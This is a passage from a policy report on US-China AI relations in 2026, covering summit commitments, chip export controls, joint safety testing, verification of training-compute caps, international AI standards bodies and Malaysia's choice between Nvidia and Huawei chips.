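It is less clear what Trump and Xi agreed on AI. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve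 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention guardrails, military decisions, the incident channel or chips. The only sources for the guardrails and the military commitment are therefore American statements, and neither has a public text that an official could later be held to.

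It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by then, and IANS took this to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's describes a separate session between experts.

### Whether the controls block talks

| Date | Chip controls | Official contact on AI risk |
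| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Wider limits of October 2023 in force | Geneva talks, with no agreement |
| November to December 2024 | Memory restrictions added in December | Statement on nuclear weapons in November |
| January to May 2026 | H200 opened to case-by-case review | Agreement in May to hold a dialogue |
| September 2026 | January policy still in force | Incident channel agreed |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule on the 16th | Shenzhen meeting on the 19th |

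China did not cancel talks when the November chip rule tightened controls, which suggests that the controls do not block talks. It does cancel talks when it is angry enough. In July 2024, for example, it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. When it wanted to retaliate over trade and technology in 2025, it restricted rare earth exports, which hurt American manufacturers far more than skipping a safety meeting would have.

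Easing the controls did not bring quick results either. The incident channel came eight months after the H200 decision, and the main resistance in September was from the American side. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi urging AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. In a May interview that Geopolitechs transcribes, Trump had explained that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a country he was competing against.

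A change in how both governments see the danger explains the timing better. Singer notes that by May 2026 models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Chinese researchers had also begun to test for extreme risks themselves, so a delegation in 2026 would have found it hard to dismiss such risks as academic.

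All this refutes only the strong version of the claim. The two governments have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of weapons, none of which requires either to admit inspectors or disclose secrets. The controls may still prevent deeper agreements, but nobody has tried to negotiate one. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to strain the détente. The leaders' next meeting, in Miami in mid-December, will give an early indication of whether it is holding.

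### Testing models in separate networks

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. An international network of these institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

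The members have run joint exercises to check whether they get the same results. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Much of the value comes from finding differences in how laboratories set up the same test, such as how they word the instructions or grade the answers.

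China is not in the international network of AI safety institutes, which began as a project of the United States and its partners. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, alongside the United States and Britain, and in February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. No export rule keeps the association out of the network, but the network's members have not brought China in.

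The controls would cause friction in sharing AI tests with Chinese organisations. Anyone may send a published test to anyone, and Chinese organisations that are not on the US Entity List can usually receive ordinary unpublished software too. But BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions behind the Chinese association, to the list in March 2025, so sharing an unpublished test with it would normally require a licence. The standards exemption might cover a test that the participants meant to publish as part of a standard. It would not cover the most sensitive tests, which would have to stay unpublished. For example, publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would help people trying to make one.

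The US Commerce Department contains both BIS, which writes the export controls, and the American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably fear that any results it shares on how well its newest model performs, and on which chips, will be used to justify the next export rule.

Singer still thinks testing should be the first topic for the two governments. He suggests that they compare how they organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive information and any specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He sets these limits because the material is dangerous, so they would apply even if there were no export controls on chips.

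Chinese and American researchers have reached some similar results without any exchange between them. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's, according to Singer. Clark's impression is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that researchers in both countries are measuring something real.

American testers also need less help than Chinese ones. DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the American institute could test DeepSeek's models in 2025 without the company's help. The leading American companies keep their weights secret and do not offer their best models in China. To test one of those models, a Chinese institute would need the developer's cooperation, which it is currently unlikely to get.

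### Whether a test result carries over to another chip

Suppose an American institute tests a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, while users in China get its answers from Huawei's Ascend chips. The weights are the same, but the answers may differ. A model generates text one word at a time, and when two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in how the chips round numbers can change which one it outputs. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

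Such differences mostly cancel out over a large test, although a small test cannot show whether they have. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the scores from two separate runs will, 95 per cent of the time, differ through chance by no more than about

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 questions and half of them answered correctly, the margin of error on the difference between the two chips' scores is 6.9 percentage points. The testers would need about 4,800 questions to detect a real difference of 2 points. They can get a much smaller margin from the same 400 questions by comparing the answers question by question. If the two chips' marks differ on only 4 per cent of the questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.04 ÷ 400), or about 2 points.

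Faulty software is a greater risk to testing than rounding. A tester who used the Nvidia serving program that corrupted DeepSeek V4-Pro's output might have reported that the model was too weak to be dangerous. An immature port to any chip can lead to the same mistake. Converting a model to a shorter number format can also lower its score, and testers who do this are testing a slightly different model from the one its users have.

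Speed matters in tests that give an AI agent a fixed amount of time. At 138 tokens a second, the rate DeepSeek reported on the Ascend 950, an agent can write almost 500,000 tokens in an hour. On a system a quarter as fast, it can write about 124,000, and it may fail to break into a practice network only because it runs out of time.

Shared testing is still possible. MLPerf already requires a model's output to reach a set accuracy whatever chip it runs on, and safety testers could do the same by checking each installation against reference answers from the developer. They could also limit agents by tokens instead of minutes, and record the chip, software version and number format with every result. The legal risk is harder to remove through technical changes. BIS warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips could break US rules, so an American institute that wanted to test a model on the hardware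 the model's Chinese users rely on would need to clear the test with BIS first.

### What a cap on training would require

Testing tells governments what a finished model can do. A more ambitious agreement would limit what developers may build, most simply by capping the computing used to train a single model. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a cap of 10^26 operations, the figure that California's 2025 law uses to define a frontier model. The size of a training run is

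operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Assume that a developer reaches 40 per cent of peak speed on Nvidia's H100, as Meta roughly did with Llama 3, and 34 per cent on Huawei's Ascend 910C, as the engineers in Shenzhen did on a small cluster. The cap then corresponds to these numbers of chips:

| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Chips needed for a one-year run |
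| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 989 trillion operations a second | About 32,500 | About 8,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 750 trillion operations a second | About 50,400 | About 12,400 |

Any developer with more chips than this could exceed the cap in the time shown. Training with 8-bit numbers can nearly double the speed and halve the number of chips needed, so negotiators would have to decide how to count operations of different bit lengths, much as BIS did for its own limits.

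A cluster of 32,500 H100s draws roughly 45 megawatts with its cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity records. Spreading the same training run over a year would take 8,000 chips and about 11 megawatts, which is no more than many ordinary data centres use. A lower cap on training runs would be much harder to police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10^24 operations. About 325 H100s could perform that many in 90 days, so the draft agreement would put any cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision.

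Inspectors would have to establish how many chips each state has, where they are and what they are being used for. Declared chips are relatively easy to count. If a state lists 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of the entries are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^300). Between visits, timed signals could confirm that the chips have not moved far.

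A chip's workload is harder to check, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes one solution. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in use, and the developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, match them to the record and repeat a short part of the training to check whether it produced the declared weights. Shavit also wants governments to monitor the chip supply, because the scheme fails if a developer can assemble a secret cluster.

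Attestation would make the fingerprints more credible. If the approved firmware kept an accurate record of the chip's work, an inspector could rely on that record without watching the chip. Current attestation identifies the firmware but does not record training runs.

### How feasible the proposals are

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend using several largely independent methods, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. The six they describe are security features built into the chips, two kinds of externally attached monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

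In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also argue that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that more access can often take their place. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre and question its staff can rely less on sophisticated hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, arguing that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology if they invest in the equipment. Ansari points out that on-chip metering has no working prototype, which supports the more cautious view of mechanisms inside the chip.

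The measures differ a good deal in how much they depend on whose chips are involved:

| Measure | What it can show | Readiness | If the chips are unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to declared sites | The chips match the list | Possible now, with access | Inspectors must first learn to identify the chips and measure their speed |
| Timed location signals | A chip is within a certain distance | Feasible soon | Both sides must trust the maker's keys |
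| Devices on network cables | How much data chips exchange | Need development and testing | Mostly still work, with adapters for each link |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are busy, and roughly how | Need development and testing | Need calibration for each model |
| Signed records kept by the chip | What the chip has been running | Need new firmware or new chips | Depend on a root of trust that one side controls |
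| Repeating part of the training | The developer's record is true | Researchers have tried it on small models | Inspectors need the same chips and software |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Possible now, with legal protection | Make no difference |

The devices on network cables deserve the most attention in a world with two families of chips, because they can work without knowing how the processors work. Training a large model requires constant heavy traffic among thousands of chips, while serving it usually involves much smaller groups, so a device that records or limits traffic between groups can detect training.

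### Unfamiliar, undeclared and smuggled chips

Export controls directly hinder inspections when each side uses its own chips. To repeat part of a Chinese training run exactly, an American inspector would need Ascend chips and the matching version of Huawei's software. Other hardware would round differently, so the inspector would have to accept approximate matches, and cheating could go undetected within that margin. But BIS's warning about Ascend chips makes using them legally risky for Americans. A Chinese inspector who examined an American chip closely enough to learn controlled details would be receiving an export. The standards exemption would not help, because the inspection's purpose is not to write a standard and the exemption does not cover advanced chip designs.

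Governments can keep export controls from obstructing inspections under an AI agreement if they choose to. US export regulations already contain an exception for international nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a similar exception for AI would have a precedent. It would have to be in place before the first inspection, and it would probably have to let inspectors buy or borrow the chips as well as look at them.

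Undeclared chips are a worse problem for inspectors than declared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. Governments concluded that checking declared sites was not enough and agreed on wider inspection powers. The natural way to look for undeclared AI chips is to compare factory output with data centre stocks. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading American designs, and its records could support this comparison. Chinese factories publish much less. Even with full access to those factories, inspectors would have missed part of Huawei's supply, because the company obtained many processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024.

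The controls give Chinese companies a reason for secrecy. A chipmaker that reveals its output, yields or suppliers helps BIS decide whom to restrict next. If an arms-control inspector later asks for the same information, the company will want to know who else will see it.

Smuggling makes it risky for Chinese owners to declare their chips honestly. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for about 14 simultaneous 90-day runs at the cap if the chips were all as fast as H100s and sat in large clusters, though many are probably in small ones. An owner who declared smuggled chips would reveal where they came from and expose the middlemen to prosecution abroad, but leaving them undeclared would put China in breach of the agreement from the first day. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by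 a certain date, but the US government would then be forgiving conduct that its controls exist to punish, and Congress might not accept that.

Counting chips would also be difficult in the United States. American companies own far larger numbers of advanced chips, so with the same percentage error a larger cluster could go uncounted. In a stock of five million chips, a 1 per cent error is 50,000 chips, which, if they were H100s, would be more than enough for a forbidden 90-day training run. Chinese negotiators would presumably insist on inspections at least as thorough as those the Americans wanted in China.

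### Chip controls as leverage

Supporters of the controls see them as a reason for China to cooperate. In Beijing in May, Bessent said that the two countries could talk about AI safety because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He doubted that China would have been as willing to talk if it were far ahead. On this view, the controls help preserve a lead that gives American negotiators leverage.

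Governments can also bargain with the controls. BIS has shown that it can reopen H200 exports by changing its licensing policy, and it suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of the trade truce. A government that can offer chips can ask for commitments in return and stop deliveries if the other side breaks them.

The more ambitious proposal is a secure-chip agreement. American rules cover nearly every factory that makes leading chips, so the United States can require all exported chips to support location checks and, later, signed records of their use. China would receive better chips than it can make, on condition that they go to declared data centres and keep reporting. If a chip stopped reporting or was moved, deliveries would stop while inspectors investigated. The United States would gain a running count of much of China's computing power, and China would have more computing power than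 it does now. The Chip Security Act could provide the first part of this system. The November 2026 rule also helps a little, because it requires data centres outside China to identify customers with Chinese owners.

AI chips are also easier to count when their supply chain runs through a few companies. If China kept buying chips abroad, its developers would have less reason to pay for a domestic industry whose output foreigners cannot see.

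Singer rejects the simplest form of this bargain, in which Washington eases the chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. There is good reason to be wary of it, because delivered chips keep working even if the buyer later abandons its promises. The secure-chip version partly answers this objection, because it would provide continuous evidence of whether the buyer was keeping its promise. A full answer would also require a way to disable the chips remotely, which is the feature Chinese officials fear most.

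The American lead in AI may work against an agreement, because it gives the United States a reason to refuse limits even as it gives China a reason to accept them. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he still opposed strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance. So far it is clearer that the export controls have helped bring China into talks than that they have helped the United States decide what it wants from those talks.

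### The second supply chain

Critics reply that export controls lose leverage the more they are used. A Chinese laboratory that cannot rely on American chips buys Huawei's, which adds computing power that the United States cannot track through its own rules. An inspector could not use Nvidia's tracking software to monitor a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia. If half of China's training capacity ran on domestic chips, even a perfect secure-chip agreement would cover only the other half, and a developer who wanted to break the cap could use the domestic chips.

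Bessent's remarks support part of this argument. After Shenzhen, he said there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was building its own chips, AsiaOne reported. Washington can't gain much by threatening to withhold a chip that Beijing has told its companies not to buy. But Bessent also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, an offer of something better than the H200 would still tempt China, and Washington will keep some leverage for a while. If Huawei catches up sooner, Washington will lose that leverage before the two governments have negotiated an agreement.

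Lifting the controls now would not restore the lost visibility. China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and its government has steered buyers away from Nvidia even when the US government allowed the sales. After the H20 dispute, Chinese buyers would not readily accept chips that send reports to an American company. The controls have probably made the second supply chain bigger and more secretive, but an agreement would have had to deal with one even without them.

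There is a case for verifying agreements with equipment that works with any maker's chips, rather than building verification around American chips. A network traffic monitor can use simple, older processors that factories in both the United States and China can make. Engineers from each side could take samples apart, and each side could build half the devices for every site. They could start on a test cluster that holds no secrets, well before their governments agree on a cap. An American company would still need to check the Entity List before sending such a device to its Chinese partners, because the exemption for standards work does not cover hardware.

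## Formal AI standards and the countries that must choose suppliers

American and Chinese engineers would have to agree on the specification of a shared traffic monitor before their governments could trust it. Delegates from the two countries still regularly agree on AI documents in a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Most of these documents cover AI management, terminology and testing, so they apply to any make of chip and are largely outside the chip dispute. But a country like Malaysia can adopt all of them and still have to decide whose chips to buy.

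### Who votes on AI at ISO and IEC

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the information technology committee that ISO and IEC share. Each participating country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. According to ANSI (2025), American companies and experts settle the US position in a group run by an industry organisation, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. A company gets no extra votes by sending more engineers, but it can gain influence by supplying the editor of a draft or the convenor who leads a working group.

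The United States holds the main administrative posts. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Information Technology* lists ANSI as the secretariat of both JTC 1 and SC 42, and ISO gives SC 42 an American chair until the end of 2027. But the subcommittee first met in Beijing, in April 2018, and a Chinese expert led one of its five main working groups in 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024):

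| Working group | Convenor's country |
| --- | --- |
| Foundational standards | Canada |
| Data | United States |
| Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Use cases and applications | Japan |
| Computational approaches and characteristics of AI systems | China |

The group with the Chinese convenor works on the subjects closest to AI chips. Its projects include ISO/IEC TR 17903, a survey of machine-learning hardware published in May 2024, and it was considering work on AI computing infrastructure. The survey describes devices and defines terms but does not specify how to build a link or a number format, so two chips can fit its descriptions and still not work together.

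SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess the harm they might do, introduce safeguards and check that staff follow them. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. A company can earn the certificate whether it runs Ascend or Nvidia chips. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes widespread interest from industry and governments, and China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081, in 2024.

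### Whether the controls reached these committees

SC 42 grew while the chip controls tightened. By September 2024 it had published 32 documents, 12 of them in the previous year, and was working on 44 more. Sixty-five countries took part, 40 as voting members and 25 as observers, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier. (SC 42's plan also gives the number of voting members as 45, which doesn't fit the total.) A third of the members were developing countries.

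The United States and China also kept attending meetings. ISO/IEC JTC 1 met in Chengdu in November 2025, and both countries are listed as participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. At the October 2024 meeting of its AI subcommittee, SC 42, near Paris, members passed 34 resolutions, unanimously unless the minutes note otherwise (*ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). Such resolutions often concern procedure, so they are only modest evidence of agreement on substance.

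There has been no boycott, which would have shown up in these figures. But the figures can't show whether American engineers attended and kept quiet, which is the damage BIS described in 2024. Interest in AI also grew so quickly that SC 42 could have expanded while losing some good contributions. Still, its work was never very exposed to export law, because management procedures and definitions involve little controlled technology, and rarely the technology that the United States most wants to protect. The standards exemption also covers most discussion of a text that the participants intend to publish.

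At the ITU, by contrast, governments and companies sit in the same meetings. It has 194 member states, and companies and universities pay to take part. Companies write many of the drafts, but states have the final say. An ordinary technical draft passes without a vote if no one raises a substantive objection during a four-week comment period. Drafts that affect regulation go through a slower procedure in which the ITU formally consults governments.

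The ITU has published more than 100 AI standards, which it calls recommendations. Many concern telecommunications, such as Y.3172 (2019), which describes where machine-learning functions belong in a 5G network, from collecting the data to acting on the result. Others are more political. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. It added that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own.

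In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It named the ITU among the bodies that had proposed AI rules, and told officials to use the American position in such organisations to counter authoritarian influence. Export controls can hinder that aim, because American engineers can win arguments against Chinese engineers only if their lawyers let them take part in the discussion. The plan therefore depends on the standards exemption that BIS widened a year earlier.

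### American packages and Chinese partnerships

The US government also wants other countries to buy American AI as a complete system. A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package includes chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and can ask for federal loans, guarantees or feasibility studies, but they must still comply with export controls.

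The Commerce Department asked industry for advice on the programme in October 2025. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that leading companies from partner countries could join the packages. When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip rules in November, it repeated that the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology". A country that accepts a package adopts several de facto standards at once, such as CUDA and NVLink, and will find it harder to replace a single layer later.

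China offers other countries less hardware but more cooperation on standards. By mid-2023 its government had signed more than 100 standards agreements with national bodies in about 65 countries and with international organisations. These typically provide for exchanging standards, training officials or recognising each other's documents. They make Chinese specifications easier to adopt but don't oblige a country to buy Chinese products.

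Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai. Brazil is also a founding member, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mainly for developing countries.

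According to Xinhua's summary of the agreement, WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. That could include standards, but none of the reported provisions gives it the power to set them, and for now it competes more with American diplomacy than with ISO. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, though, and has fewer than half as many members as SC 42 has participating countries.

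China's open-weight models have probably had more practical effect than either programme. Anyone can download DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models and adapt them to a local language. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had earlier used American models as a base. The Chinese models run on Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones, so a country can take its models from China and its chips from the United States, a combination that neither government's preferred package would provide.

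American rules complicate that mixture only in limited cases. In May 2025 BIS warned companies about allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that BIS was concerned with work for Chinese-headquartered parties that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company could end up on the Entity List for such work even if it had broken no export rule. A Thai hospital running Qwen on its own Nvidia servers would be doing something very different from the work that concerned BIS.

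### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS issued a broader warning on the same day, 13 May 2025, stating in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. BIS replaced the release within days, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). In the version now online, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS refers only to "alerting industry to the risks". China had meanwhile accused the United States of "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025).

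The softer press release made less difference than it might seem, because the legal argument is in a separate document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item covered by US export rules if they know somebody has broken those rules in connection with it.

BIS reasons that advanced Chinese chips probably fall into this category because their designers are likely to have used American software, or their factories American technology. If so, sending the design to the factory and sending the finished chip back each probably required a US licence. The deal could also have needed a licence if a listed company such as Huawei took part. If the companies did not have those licences, BIS presumes that making the chip involved a violation.

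The guidance also helps BIS prove that a user knew about a violation. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and BIS has now said publicly that it is. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, compares this to BIS's publication in 2022 of a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of US controls. After that, anyone who serviced one of the planes could hardly plead ignorance. Lichtenbaum is a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling and once ran export administration at the Commerce Department.

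BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but said the list was incomplete, and the presumption extends to any chip by a Chinese-headquartered designer that exceeds the limits in entry 3A090. Huawei rates the first chip of its newer Ascend 950 generation at about 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 8,000, so the presumption probably covers that chip even though it is not on the list. Users cannot rely on the ordinary licence exceptions either, because a violation of General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver, as Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* explains.

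### A data centre with both kinds of chip

Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials later took an even wider view in meetings with industry groups, treating most activities connected with such a chip as possible violations, including some by companies that never handle one. He finds the legal basis unclear because a company that sells a part for a server is arguably not using or servicing the chip inside it. In August 2025 he was still urging BIS to put its interpretation in an official document.

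For a data centre outside China with both Nvidia and Ascend servers, the position is roughly this:

| Activity | BIS's position |
| --- | --- |
| Using Ascend 910C servers | Risks a violation, in written guidance |
| Obtaining an Ascend chip solely to find out what it can do | No enforcement, in written guidance |
| Selling a part to a company that will put it in an Ascend server | Grounds for enforcement, according to officials |
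| Updating software that supports the Ascend chips | Counts as servicing them, according to officials |
| Using Nvidia servers in the next room | Not covered by the warning |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because BIS can cut off an operator's access to American goods as well as fine it. A Malaysian or Brazilian operator with no American business might ignore a fine, but losing that access would mean no new Nvidia chips and perhaps no support for the ones it has. Lichtenbaum also advises American suppliers to find out whether their customers may have Chinese chips and to get confirmation that those customers comply with the rules. An operator with a few Ascend servers should therefore expect questions from the companies that sell it switches, storage and software.

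The operator could put the Ascend servers in a separate building, with separate staff and suppliers. That would reassure American suppliers, who could show that their products were not supporting the Chinese chips, but it would not make using the chips lawful. BIS tells users to ask their supplier whether the bureau authorised both the transfer of the design to the factory and the return of the finished chip. Huawei probably cannot show that it has both authorisations.

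The warning appears to remain in place. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes it as BIS flagging a risk of violations. Outside China, the warning's main effect is probably to make cautious companies avoid Ascend chips, as IEEE's lawyers avoided Huawei's reviewers in 2019. It is much less likely to change behaviour in China, where the government wants companies to use the chips.

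### Licences for five countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This makes US chips harder to buy in five of the markets where the United States competes with China. Indonesia and Brazil had joined WAICO four months earlier, but the rule doesn't link the licence requirement to WAICO membership, and the published accounts of WAICO's founding don't list the other three countries as members.

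American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor with Nvidia chips more easily than a Malaysian company can. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicted that the rule would raise costs for Thai data centres and give American cloud firms an advantage. The exemption fits the policy of spreading American technology, but it favours renting chips from an American company over owning them.

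The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. In May 2025, BIS criticised the Biden administration's framework for damaging relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The new rule affects five countries, far fewer than that framework, but its effect on them is similar.

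It is too early to know how many applications BIS will approve under the rule, but delay alone costs data centre operators money. Those that have borrowed for a building and a power connection pay interest while they wait for the chips.

### Malaysia's choices

Most of the AI computing announced for Malaysia is American. In December 2023 Nvidia and the Malaysian group YTL announced a data-centre project in Johor worth up to $4.3 billion. In May 2024 Microsoft promised to invest about $2.2 billion and Google about $2 billion. These sums cover buildings and other infrastructure as well as chips, so they overstate what Malaysia has bought from Nvidia.

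Malaysia has bought more from China in telecommunications. Its first 5G network uses equipment from Sweden's Ericsson, but U Mobile, which is building the second, chose Huawei and ZTE. There is much less evidence that Malaysia has bought Chinese AI chips. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS's warning, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said Malaysia would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors by 2026 and run a DeepSeek model on them. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The trade ministry said the government had not endorsed the project, and Huawei told Bloomberg it had sold no Ascend chips in the country.

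Chinese customers matter to Malaysia too, because they rent a good deal of computing there. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to invest about $2.1 billion in a Malaysian AI hub, the trade minister said in 2024. The United States has since narrowed this business. In July 2025 Malaysia itself began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. BIS's May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement still covered Chinese-owned companies abroad followed questions about whether such companies in places like Malaysia had been able to buy advanced chips, as Quartz (2026) reported. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers regarded it as a clarification, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

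The November rule also restricted rented computing. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. A Johor data centre could therefore still help choose TikTok videos, but above the threshold it would need a licence to serve a Chinese company training a large language model. If Malaysian operators lose such customers, they will have less reason to build data centres and perhaps less money to spend on a second kind of chip.

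A Malaysian operator that did install both kinds of chip could run the same downloaded model and most of the same PyTorch code on both, and a single ISO/IEC 42001 management system could cover the whole company. Each kind would need its own kernels, drivers, links between chips, spare parts, monitoring, and code to verify each chip's signature. The operator would also need engineers who understand Ascend, and they are scarce outside China.

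In return, the country might get better prices and some protection if one supplier fails. AMD could compete with Nvidia on price, but its chips need the same American licence, so only a supplier outside American control protects against the US government refusing one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator plans an expansion that will earn $40 million a year, but a US licence arrives six months late and it loses $20 million. If it already ran some Ascend chips, it could use more of them for 30 per cent of the new capacity and lose only $14 million. If keeping the second platform costs $1.5 million a year, it is worth having when the yearly chance of such a delay is above 25 per cent, since a quarter of the $6 million it would save is $1.5 million.

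That calculation assumes that BIS doesn't mind. If owning Ascend chips raises the chance of a delay by 10 percentage points, the second platform pays only when

20 × p > 14 × (p + 0.10) + 1.5

where p is the chance of a delay without the Ascend chips and the amounts are in millions of dollars. The threshold rises from 25 per cent to about 48 per cent. Huawei's supply is a further doubt, because it has struggled to make enough chips for China.

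An operator can protect itself more cheaply by staying ready to switch suppliers. It can build its services on open-weight models and ordinary PyTorch, avoid Nvidia-only kernels where speed allows, and buy Ascend chips only if a licence fails to arrive. Adding a second platform would then take several months, but the operator would not have given BIS a reason to refuse the licence.

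## How much of the fragmentation the controls caused

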